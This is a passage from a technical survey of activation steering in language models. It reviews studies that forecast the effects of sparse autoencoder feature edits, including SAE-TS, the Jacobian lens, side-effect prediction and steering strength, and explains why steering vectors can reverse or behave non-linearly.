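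|---|---|---|
| The feature's decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |

London accounts for some of the gap. On the smaller model, the decoder direction scored 0.006 on that topic and SAE-TS scored 0.538. Without London, the three averages are 0.144, 0.238 and 0.338, so the order stays the same. On the larger model, the difference-in-means vector beat SAE-TS on four of the nine topics. The drift from London into fashion and exhibitions happened with the SAE-TS vector at a strength of 160, above its best strength of 100.

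Subtracting Mb may also have raised the scores in an unintended way. Steering with −Mb alone increased the coherence rating from about 0.64 to 0.72, but it also filled the texts with proper nouns. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini may have rated the texts higher because of these names.

SAE-TS forecasts the features of the finished text, read again at the layer of the edit. It doesn't forecast which features in later layers will change during the forward pass. A wedding feature could rise in the finished text because later layers responded to the edit directly, or because the model had already written "bride" and continued on that topic. The forecast includes both effects, which is an advantage for someone who only wants to know what the text will be about. The designed vectors score well at steering, but this is only indirect evidence that the predicted ŷ is close to the measured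 y for a new vector.

Grouping features by their measured effects also gives different results from grouping them by their decoder directions. Chalnev and colleagues looked by hand for features related to weddings in an earlier Gemma model. Searching for similar effects led them to features for invitations, venues and newly-weds, while searching for similar decoder directions led them to features for parents and siblings.

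### Designing vectors without steered text

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) reuses the linear map to steer toward several features at once. It replaces the single column M_j with a weighted sum of columns, with larger weights for the features that matter more to the target.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids generating steered text altogether. The method needs only a set of ordinary texts and a set with the desired property. For each SAE feature, Morise records how often it is active in each set, and looks for a vector that would bring the first set's rates closer to the second's. The measure of distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

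H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

for a feature with rates p and q, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as the feature's being on or off reveals more about which set a text came from.

To forecast how a vector v changes these rates, Morise treats v as an input to the same SAE. The rate p of a feature with encoder row w changes by approximately

β p(1 − p)(w · v)

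where β is a constant. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature active half the time and about 0.01 for one active 1% of the time, so the forecast assumes that rare features hardly respond to a small push. The method adds features to the vector one at a time, choosing whichever reduces the total divergence most, and rules out those that would move the text too far from ordinary language.

Morise applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was prompted to write a question about a topic without being told what kind of question to ask. The seven kinds included questions about causes and questions about alternatives. At the best steering strength, the score for asking the intended kind was above 0.9 for four kinds, about 0.7 for two and about 0.6 for one. The vectors scored higher than an earlier SAE-based method on all but one kind.

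The forecast leaves out the layers after the edit and assumes that the rates stay about the same from one generated token to the next. Morise briefly edited a single layer and found that the divergence changed in later layers too, but used this to diagnose the edit rather than to design the vector.

### Input features and output features

Forecasts of this kind still depend on choosing suitable features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, test each feature with a single run of the model. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens with the highest results. Two scores then compare this list with what the feature does:

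- The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list.
- The output score measures how much an edit to the feature promotes a token on the list.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the largest feature value found there. They take the listed token that now ranks highest and compute

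P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank among all V tokens in the vocabulary and p its probability. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. A feature for "hair" that gave one of its tokens a probability of 0.8 would score about 0.8. The test does involve an edit, so it's a cheap trial rather than a forecast from the dictionary alone.

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and in the layers between, both scores were low. A low output score in a middle layer could mean that the feature does little or that it promotes tokens that aren't on its list. As mentioned above, that list is often a poor guide in middle layers.

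Few features scored high on both. Those that did often made the model write words that commonly appear with the feature's main token, rather than the token itself. For example, one feature for "contact" produced sentences full of "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then steered with features above various output-score thresholds and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each text. Without a threshold, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text. Requiring a score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no difference. Filtering still helped among late layers alone, so the score does more than identify the right depth. But the test is partly circular, because the score and the count both increase when a feature promotes the same 20 tokens.

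AxBench is a more independent check because it grades concept, instruction-following and fluency separately. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the average score was 0.293 for all features and 0.546 for those with an output score of at least 0.1. For layer 31, the corresponding scores were 0.387 and 0.470. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower scores Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. Compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results, the gain was 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31.

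Each AxBench concept comes with its own feature, so removing a feature removes its concept. The higher average shows that the output score can identify features that won't steer well, but not that better features exist for the removed concepts.

### Choosing several features

Other methods rank all features by how much their activity differs between texts with and without the desired property, then steer with the top k. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* shows that this ranking can leave out useful features. In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, steering success rose quickly with k and then levelled off or fell.

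The researchers also built 32 sets of features, each combining the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. A few of 32 noisy results would probably beat the top 100 by chance, so this is weak evidence that those sets are better unless they also beat it on new prompts.

They attribute the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these can rank low even though they would help with steering. Their method therefore also includes features whose decoder directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones, and gives less weight to those that are less similar. With features ranked by mean activation, this raised the success rate for detoxifying Llama 2 7B's text from 80.8% to 85.3%. On Gemma 2 2B, the same change had almost no effect (73.77% against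 73.79%). Most of the other gains were two percentage points or less.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to estimate an activation's effect on the output across many contexts, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer,

J_l = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the vector of token t after layer l and h(final, t′) is the vector of the same or a later token after the last layer. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. For a vector h in layer l, the lens then gives

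softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones the vector disposes the model to say, now or later in the text.

Anthropic uses the lens mainly to read what a model is representing, but the same matrix can be used to forecast the effects of an edit. Adding αd in layer l should change the final vector by αJ_l d on average, so W_U J_l d shows which logits the edit will raise. Multiplying d directly by W_U, as Arad and colleagues do for their token lists, assumes that J_l is the identity matrix, which would mean that later layers don't respond to the edit at all.

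Once J_l has been computed, this forecast takes almost no compute per feature. But it averages over contexts, which can hide effects that differ between them. If an edit raises the logit for "Paris" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the forecast is no change, which is wrong in every context. The average also combines the effect on the next token with effects much later in the text. Anthropic's researchers tried versions that counted only the present token or kept attention fixed, and found that their qualitative results held.

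Like the map in SAE-TS, the lens can also be used in reverse, to choose an edit that produces a desired effect. Each row of W_U J_l is the direction in layer l with the largest predicted effect on one token's logit per unit of length. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) adds multiples of these directions to the residual stream to promote or suppress tokens. However, Chalnev and colleagues fitted the SAE-TS map to edits strong enough to change the text, while J_l contains only slopes at the unedited state and so can't show what happens beyond a threshold or a plateau.

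The standard lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, the lens's readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The readings are mostly noise in the early layers and show little beyond the next token in the last layers.

Some forecasts are about which layer to edit rather than which feature. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes work by Billa, who measured, without steering the model, how sensitive each layer is to disturbance. Steering worked less well at more sensitive layers, with a rank correlation of −0.706 across 26 layers from five families of models. Within one family the correlation reached −0.990, but the 26 layers average only about five per family.

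### Predicting side effects from the dictionary

None of these methods directly forecasts how many other features an edit will disturb in a later layer. Duan tested whether statistics computed before the edit can do so, using 300 SAE features in each of four models:

| Model | SAE type | Edited at | Measured at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | ReLU | input to layer 8 | input to layer 10 |
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | layer 4 | layer 5 |
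| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU | layer 12 | layer 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | layer 16 | layer 20 |

Duan added each feature's decoder direction, at a strength of 1, to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. The feature was highly active in some passages and inactive or nearly so in others, and some passages were chosen at random. Adding a fixed amount avoids the sign changes that clamping can cause.

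Duan then measured two properties of each edit. Stability is how consistently it changes the logits. If Δℓ_i is the vector of logit changes in passage i and Δℓ̄ is its average over passages, then

stability = average over i of |cos(Δℓ_i, Δℓ̄)|

A value of 1 means the edit always changes the logits along the same line. A signed version without the absolute value also gives lower scores to edits that push the logits in opposite directions in different passages.

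Collateral change is the number of later features that move by more than 0.05, averaged over passages. Duan counts only features from a fixed panel of frequently active ones. For comparisons between features, Duan divides the count by the average length of Δℓ_i, so that an edit doesn't score better just because it has a smaller effect. The count includes intended changes, so if someone raises a feature for Texas in order to raise one for saying "Austin", the second rise counts as collateral change. The threshold is the same for all four SAEs, whose feature values have different scales, so the counts aren't comparable between models.

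The predictors come from four groups of statistics:

- Geometry includes the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and crowding. Crowding is the average absolute cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
- Activation statistics describe how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- Co-activation statistics describe which other features are active at the same time.
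- The direct-logit footprint describes the result of multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, including its length and how widely it spreads over tokens.

Duan expected crowded features to cause more collateral change because their directions overlap with more of the directions that later features respond to. A linear regression on these statistics then predicted the measured properties of features that Duan had left out when fitting it. The table gives rank correlations between prediction and measurement, where 1 would mean that the predicted order was exactly right. "All" covers every group but leaves out how strongly the feature is normally active:

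| Model | Signed stability, geometry | Signed stability, all | Collateral count, geometry | Collateral count, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.517 | 0.554 | 0.512 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.389 | 0.590 | 0.087 | 0.613 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.293 | 0.396 | 0.329 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.447 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

These forecasts were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. Averaged over eight measures of an edit's effects, their correlation with the actual results was higher than that of forecasts based on frequency alone by 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. In Gemma, though, the correlation for the absolute version of stability was only 0.028.

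The most useful single statistic differed between models. In GPT-2, crowding had a correlation of 0.466 with the collateral count. In Pythia and Llama, the length of the direct-logit footprint correlated most strongly with collateral change, at 0.391 and 0.464. In Gemma, the strongest correlation was between encoder vector length and signed stability, at 0.350. A rule of thumb from one model, such as avoiding crowded features, may therefore be of little use in another.

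Some of these statistics could be predicting only how large an edit's effect is. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, so a strength of 1 adds a longer vector for some features than for others. This length had a correlation of 0.727 with the size of the logit change. Duan removed the influence of effect size and normal activation from the stability measurements and repeated the test. The correlations for signed stability were then 0.556 in GPT-2, 0.490 in Pythia, 0.366 in Llama and 0.237 in Gemma. For collateral change in Llama, dividing the count by the effect size lowered the correlation from 0.631 to 0.474.

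### Screening features on new text

The practical test is whether the forecasts help someone choose features. Duan trained the regression on some features and used it to rank others by a combination of high stability and low collateral change. Groups of 25 to 32 features with the best and worst predictions, which Duan calls clean and messy, then went through the same edit on new passages. Duan chose the groups so that their predicted effect sizes were similar. These are the results for the main set of predictors in each model, which was geometry alone for GPT-2 and all groups for the others:

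| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral per effect, clean | Collateral per effect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In GPT-2, the features whose effects were forecast well were more stable and caused 13% less collateral change relative to the size of their effect. The difference in stability is well established, but the difference in collateral change is not statistically significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

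In Pythia, only the gain in stability was statistically significant. The clean features also changed the logits more than the messy ones did, despite the attempt to match the groups, so part of the gain may come from stronger effects.

Llama had the largest reduction in collateral change, at 26%, and the two groups had almost the same effect size and stability. With a dictionary four times as large for the same layers, the reduction was about 15% and no longer statistically significant. The forecasts were still nearly as good as with the smaller dictionary, so a decent correlation doesn't guarantee a useful selection.

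In Gemma, the clean group caused about 4% less collateral change than the messy group, and its stability was lower, though not significantly. A random group is a more relevant comparison than the messy group, because someone without a forecast would not know which features were clean or messy. Duan's random group in Gemma had a collateral score of 0.434, almost the same as the clean group's 0.433. In GPT-2, the random group scored 3.83, between the clean and messy groups, and the clean group's advantage over it was not significant.

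The screening results are also limited to small edits, and they may not hold at the strengths people use for steering. Chalnev and colleagues' London vector worked best at a strength of 100 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where Duan edited at a strength of 1. If the decoder directions have length 1, as is usual, Duan's edits there were about a hundredth as large as one that visibly steers the text. In GPT-2, Duan also tried strengths of 0.5 and 2. The clean features stayed more stable at both, but at a strength of 2 their advantage in collateral change was no longer significant.

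### Predicting the strength a feature needs

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues tried to forecast how strongly each feature must be steered before the model's behaviour changes. They chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and dropped those that barely affected the output. For each remaining feature, they tried eight strengths between 0.25 and 20 and recorded the lowest one that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by at least 10 percentage points.

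Their main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. It is nearly the same as Duan's crowding and requires only the SAE's weights. In Gemma 2, features in denser neighbourhoods tended to need less strength:

| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | Rank correlation of density with required strength | Cross-validated R² |
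|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 | 0.068 |
| 2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 89 | −0.435 | −0.005 |
| 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 | 0.047 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 | 0.025 |
| 9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 | −0.698 |

The last column shows how well a regression on density and two other statistics predicts the logarithm of the required strength for features it wasn't fitted to. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average for every feature, and a negative value is worse than that. So density gives some indication of which features need less strength, but the regression can't accurately predict how much strength a feature needs.

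Khan and colleagues attribute the low R² to the small number of strengths they tried. That can't be the whole explanation, because they calculated the rank correlations from the same coarse values. With 54 to 89 features, a few badly wrong predictions would be enough to lower R² sharply while leaving the ranking mostly intact.

A rough ranking can still be useful. The researchers called a feature easy to steer if it needed a strength of 3 or less. Given one easy and one hard feature, their forecasts for Gemma 2 ranked the two correctly 61% to 82% of the time. With the larger SAE, density also predicted the required strength better than a trial run at a strength of 1. The change in refusal rate in that trial had a correlation of only −0.339 with the required strength.

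The relationship between density and required strength was weaker in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was −0.188 in layer 15 and −0.220 in layer 23. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was close to zero among features that reached the threshold, and features that never reached it tended to have denser neighbourhoods. In layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, steering often made the text incoherent, and density had no clear relationship with the required strength.

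Khan and colleagues suggest that when many other features point in similar directions to the one being steered, the edit also moves the state along those neighbours. If two decoder directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units along one also moves the state 2 units along the other. This helps steer the model towards refusal if the neighbour also promotes refusal. In layer 20 of the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

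The result of that comparison follows partly from how the researchers defined the refusal direction, which was the average of the decoder directions they had selected. A feature surrounded by other selected features is bound to have neighbours close to this average. The gains from adding similar features, described above, do fit the same explanation, but that explanation also implies that density should help much less when a feature's neighbours are unrelated to the intended behaviour.

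### Are crowded features better or worse to steer?

Khan and colleagues found that crowded features need less strength to steer, but Duan found that in GPT-2 they disturb more features in later layers. Overlap between features could cause both effects, since an edit that spreads to neighbouring directions may produce the intended behaviour with less strength and also change things it was not meant to affect.

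This is an inference from two studies that measured different things in mostly different models. Khan and colleagues measured refusal in generated text, but not side effects. Duan counted changes in later features after very small edits, without testing how the edits affected behaviour. Both studied Gemma 2 2B, but in different layers. In Duan's test on held-out features, the link between crowding and collateral change was weak in Gemma, where crowding alone predicted the collateral count with a correlation of 0.172, compared with 0.433 in GPT-2 and −0.054 in Pythia.

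Even if both results hold for the same features, crowded ones could still be the better choice. Suppose a crowded feature needs a strength of 2 to change the behaviour and moves unrelated features by a total of 15 per unit of strength. An isolated feature needs a strength of 5 to produce the same change and moves unrelated features by 8 per unit. At equal strength, the crowded feature has nearly twice the side effects. But for the same change in behaviour, it moves unrelated features by a total of 30, while the isolated feature moves them by 40.

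Duan's measure of collateral change per effect is closer to this second comparison, but it divides by the change in all logits rather than by progress toward an intended behaviour. Khan and colleagues propose measuring side effects both at a shared strength of 1 and at the lowest strength that works for each feature, which would show whether crowded features still have worse side effects when edited only as strongly as needed.

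## Why the same edit can have different effects

Most of the forecasts described above make a single prediction per feature, such as which logits the edit will raise or how strong it must be. Such a prediction is useful only if the edit has roughly the same effect each time, but the effect can change with the prompt, the edit's strength and any other edits made at the same time.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

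Researchers first measured this systematically with difference-in-means vectors. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested such vectors on 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets cover a character trait or a behaviour. Each item is a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour, and the researchers measured

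m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to m. The slope is the item's steerability. If it is negative, the vector pushes the model toward the opposite answer.

Tan and colleagues found items with negative slopes for every behaviour they tested, meaning that the steering vector had the opposite of its intended effect on those items. In several datasets, almost half of the items had negative slopes. Some datasets split into two clusters, and the vector worked as intended on one but had the opposite effect on the other. Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which hide these reversals.

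Part of the cause was the answer format. The researchers had randomised whether A or B showed the behaviour, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Yet some behaviours were easier to steer when the intended answer was A and others when it was B, and "Yes" and "No" made a similar difference. Suppose an edit raises the intended answer's logit by 1, and also raises B's by 2 whatever B stands for. Then m rises by 3 when B is the intended answer and falls by 1 when A is. The average change is +1, even though the edit lowers m on half of the items. Biases like this explained much of the variation between items in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

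Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets and a single steering strength. Steering moved about a third of all items the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. At 50%, an item is as likely to move the wrong way as the right way. These figures count reversals of every size, so they don't show how often the model's answer changed.

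The researchers also found two checks that help identify behaviours that are hard to steer. The first is whether the activation differences from individual training examples point in similar directions. When they did, the vector had larger effects and fewer reversals. When they were scattered, their average represented few of them well. The second is whether the activations for the two kinds of answer separate cleanly along the vector. Vectors worked better when they did. Both checks take little compute because they need only the training examples, but they don't identify the particular prompts on which a vector will have the opposite of its intended effect.

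Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors on prompts with added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. The vectors generally still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for steering, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it otherwise wouldn't.

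### Removing one feature in many contexts

Those experiments followed only two logits. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compared the changes in all of them. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, removes the same SAE feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active. In each context, they replace the model's vector with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, once in full and once without the feature, and compute

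Δ = logits(ĥ − zd) − logits(ĥ)

where z is the feature's value and d its decoder direction. Both runs use the reconstruction, so the SAE's error doesn't distort the comparison.

In the edited layer, the change always lies along d, and only its size depends on the context. Hoang and colleagues measure how much of this consistency remains at the output by scaling every Δ to length 1 and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. They count a feature as having one consistent direction if the average is at least 0.80. At that threshold, a typical Δ has a cosine of about 0.9 with the shared direction, and the part that varies between contexts is about half as large as the part that stays the same.

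A low average can have several causes. If removing a feature raises certain tokens in half of the contexts and lowers the same tokens in the other half, the average is close to zero, even though all the changes lie on one line. The researchers therefore also test whether the changes point in opposite directions along a line, form a few separate clusters, or combine a small number of shared directions. They call a feature's effects diffuse if the changes spread over many directions, and undefined if the changes fit none of the categories.

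### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effects to depend on its role, which they describe with two terms borrowed from programming. A value-like feature stands for the same information in every context. In their example, a feature for Paris could matter in a question about France's capital, a text on Europe's cities or holiday advice, so removing it might affect similar tokens each time.

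A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. For example, a copying feature might help the model write "apple" after one prompt and "car" after another. Removing the feature would then lower the logit for "apple" in the first case and for "car" in the second, even though the feature supports the same operation in both.

To find value-like features, the researchers used prompts asking which country a city is in. They looked for the smallest set of features that, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, makes the model answer "Japan" without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. For the ReLU SAE, the search selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features, a fifth of the dictionary. Many of the selected features therefore probably have little to do with countries specifically.

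The pointer-like features came from four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule:

- repeating the word that followed an earlier copy of a sequence
- giving the label that the prompt attaches to certain words
- applying rules about invented categories
- translating single words, which also requires knowing the vocabulary

The researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and did not depend on a few particular prompts. This left 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE.

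All the experiments used the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The three SAEs were a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, a variant of TopK that learns several nested dictionaries at once. The table covers all the pointer-like features, and the value-like features with measurable effects in at least eight contexts. It counts a pointer-like feature once for each task it was selected for.

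| Features | Total | One direction | Another simple pattern | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,090 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 435 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 533 | 452 | 759 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |

Almost no feature had one consistent direction, and value-like features were no more likely to have one than pointer-like features. But between 14% and 37% of the value-like features had another simple pattern, usually a combination of a few shared directions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might raise "Japan" in one prompt and favour Spanish over French in another. The direction could also change if the edit crosses a later threshold in only some contexts, as in the example with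 features a, b and c above.

These results fit the low stability that Duan measured for edits in the same layer of the same model, but they may not hold for other layers or larger models. More than half of the features in the table have undefined effects. These features failed the test for a single direction, and Hoang and colleagues draw no further conclusions about them. Another 8,750 value-like features had too few measurable effects to classify.

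The test is also strict in ways that matter for steering. It compares changes across the whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a feature could reliably change the logit for "France" and still fail because the other logits changed differently each time. Because every Δ is scaled to length 1, contexts where removing the feature had little effect count as much as contexts where it had a large one, and very weak effects may point in almost arbitrary directions. The counts also treat a feature with an average similarity of 0.75 the same as one with an average of zero.

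An edit can have a diffuse effect on the logits and still have a predictable effect on behaviour. When Hoang and colleagues removed all nine of the TopK SAE's features for the labelling task together, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Someone could therefore predict that the model will fail at the task without knowing which tokens' logits will rise or fall. A fixed vector probably can't make the model copy one particular word, since these features affect whichever word the prompt calls for.

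### One direction, four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to two assumptions that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in July 2024. The first, "intensity as scaling", is the usual view that changing the strength of an edit makes its effect larger or smaller. The second, "composition as addition", is that adding two feature vectors represents the presence of both features.

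Hewitt's first experiment produced a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model toward the first task alone, α₂v toward the second alone, and so on. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment, which Hewitt chose because the model's ordinary answers are already slightly positive, so a positive target would have been too easy to reach.

The second experiment used two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Adding both steers it toward a third, unrelated task.

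Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent. Training uses prompts paired with responses that suit a task, and adjusts the vector's entries so that the steered model is more likely to write those responses. In the first experiment, the same vector is trained to do this for a different task at each strength. The training objective also includes a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Such penalties limit how far the steered model's predictions move from the original ones.

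Thresholds in later layers are enough to make such vectors possible. Suppose three neurons in an MLP start to respond at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Ignoring normalisation, the MLP can combine them into

max(0, α − 1) − 2 · max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

This is zero up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is zero again from α = 3 onward. The MLP therefore writes something only when α is between 1 and 3. With four such ranges in a row, each with a different output, one direction would have four separate effects depending on α.

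The second result needs even less. Let x and y be the amounts of two vectors in the stream, and suppose that three later features respond to them as follows:

| Later feature | Only x (x = 1, y = 0) | Only y (x = 0, y = 1) | Both (x = 1, y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x − y) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, y − x) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, x + y − 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each vector alone activates one feature, but together they activate only the third feature. A real model may well do this in a more complicated way, but the example shows why testing two edits separately can't rule out a new effect from combining them. Kendiukhov's joint ablations in Geneformer weren't additive either, though the combined effects were mostly just smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

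### Are optimised directions natural?

However, Hewitt trained the vectors to have exactly these properties. Vectors from an SAE or from averaged activations might behave more regularly, because they come from states that the model reaches on its own.

Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call vectors made by averaging activations more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. The trained vectors tend to steer better while preserving the quality of the text, and an average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object. Hewitt accepts that some definition of naturalness may rule out the counterexamples, and invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to propose one and show that it does.

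Some evidence suggests that the usual steering vectors may not be the directions the model itself uses to represent concepts. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts down into SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, using four steering methods and five layers. If a steering vector and an SAE feature both captured a concept, the feature should be among the vector's main components. The matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Steering methods and SAEs clearly don't find the same directions here, but the fault could lie as easily with the SAE features or their labels as with the steering vectors.

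Braun and colleagues used one method, difference-in-means, to train vectors on the same examples in seven prompt formats. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the formats steered about equally well on average. Because nearly perpendicular vectors can steer the same behaviour, it's hard to say which one represents it.

Hewitt's reply is incomplete because good steering shows that later layers respond to a vector, but not that they ever receive anything like it when the model processes ordinary text. In their work on plateaus, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a small difference between feature directions and random directions, and a definition of naturalness could start from that difference.

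Hewitt's experiments prove that such vectors exist, but they don't measure how often an ordinary SAE feature behaves like one. Hewitt grants that some directions may be truly linear, but argues that linearity isn't dependable enough to base safety work on. This is a reason to test an edit at the strength it will run at, together with any other edits it will run with.

### Labels that describe when a feature is active

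The effect of steering with an SAE feature can also change with the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features labeled, as usual, from the texts that activate them most. People often check such a label by steering with the feature at one typical strength, and Arad and colleagues' output score also comes from a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead tried a range of positive and negative strengths with one feature, several features together, and random directions of matching size. They call this table of conditions a steering grid.

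Their clearest case is a feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Based on the texts that activate it most, they labelled it as an AI's disclaimers about itself, with comparisons to humans. They asked the model three open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, and collected 12 answers to each. Without steering, 97.2% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Steering at a strength of −200, a magnitude about a quarter of the typical length of the layer's vectors, reduced the share to 61.1%.

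That drop is consistent with the label. But the model also wrote as "we" far more often, which the label gave no reason to expect. It did so in 5.6% of the answers without steering and in all of them at −200. The steered text was about as varied as normal text, so it had not simply broken down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but it would be more accurate to call it a second effect, since most of the steered answers still contained a disclaimer.

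In Qwen3-1.7B, strengthening a feature with a similar label made disclaimers rarer. The researchers asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 96 answers at each strength:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The number of disclaimers fell when the feature's value rose, which should not happen if the feature simply controlled disclaimers. At +500, the model instead adopted a contemplative voice and in one answer described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Labellers who saw the steered texts without knowing how they were produced described the feature as a philosophical framing applied to any topic, which nobody had suggested from the unsteered texts.

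The Qwen result is weaker than it looks, because much of the text at +500 was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. Two other Qwen features show why this check matters. Strengthening a feature for humans creating art raised the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary from 50.0% to 98.6% at +500, as expected of an ordinary steering direction. For a feature about metaphysical questions, that share fell sharply at +1000, but 88.9% of those answers were loops or jumbled words, so the drop is not good evidence that the model had moved on to another subject.

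Common automatic checks can miss this kind of damage. The standard test that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used flags very short answers and immediate repetition of a word or character. It flagged nothing in some conditions where vocabulary variety had dropped to about a third of its normal level. Text that repeats whole phrases passes such a test, so researchers who rely on it could mistake broken text for a new behaviour.

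How often labels fail in this way is unknown. So far there is one clean case, in Gemma, and one partial case, in Qwen. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance. It flagged one, which they rejected after reading the texts. But the rule also missed the disclaimer feature that had prompted the search, and steering strengths high enough to change Qwen's style usually also made its text repetitive. A model that stays coherent over a wider range of strengths would give a better estimate.

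### Features that matter more together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered with three Qwen features at once: the disclaimer feature, one for the philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Suppressing any one of them alone at a strength of −500 left the model's answers to everyday requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers kept the form of a recipe but had meaningless codes where the content should be. This happened in none of the 360 answers with five other sets of three features, which they had matched for the size of the edit.

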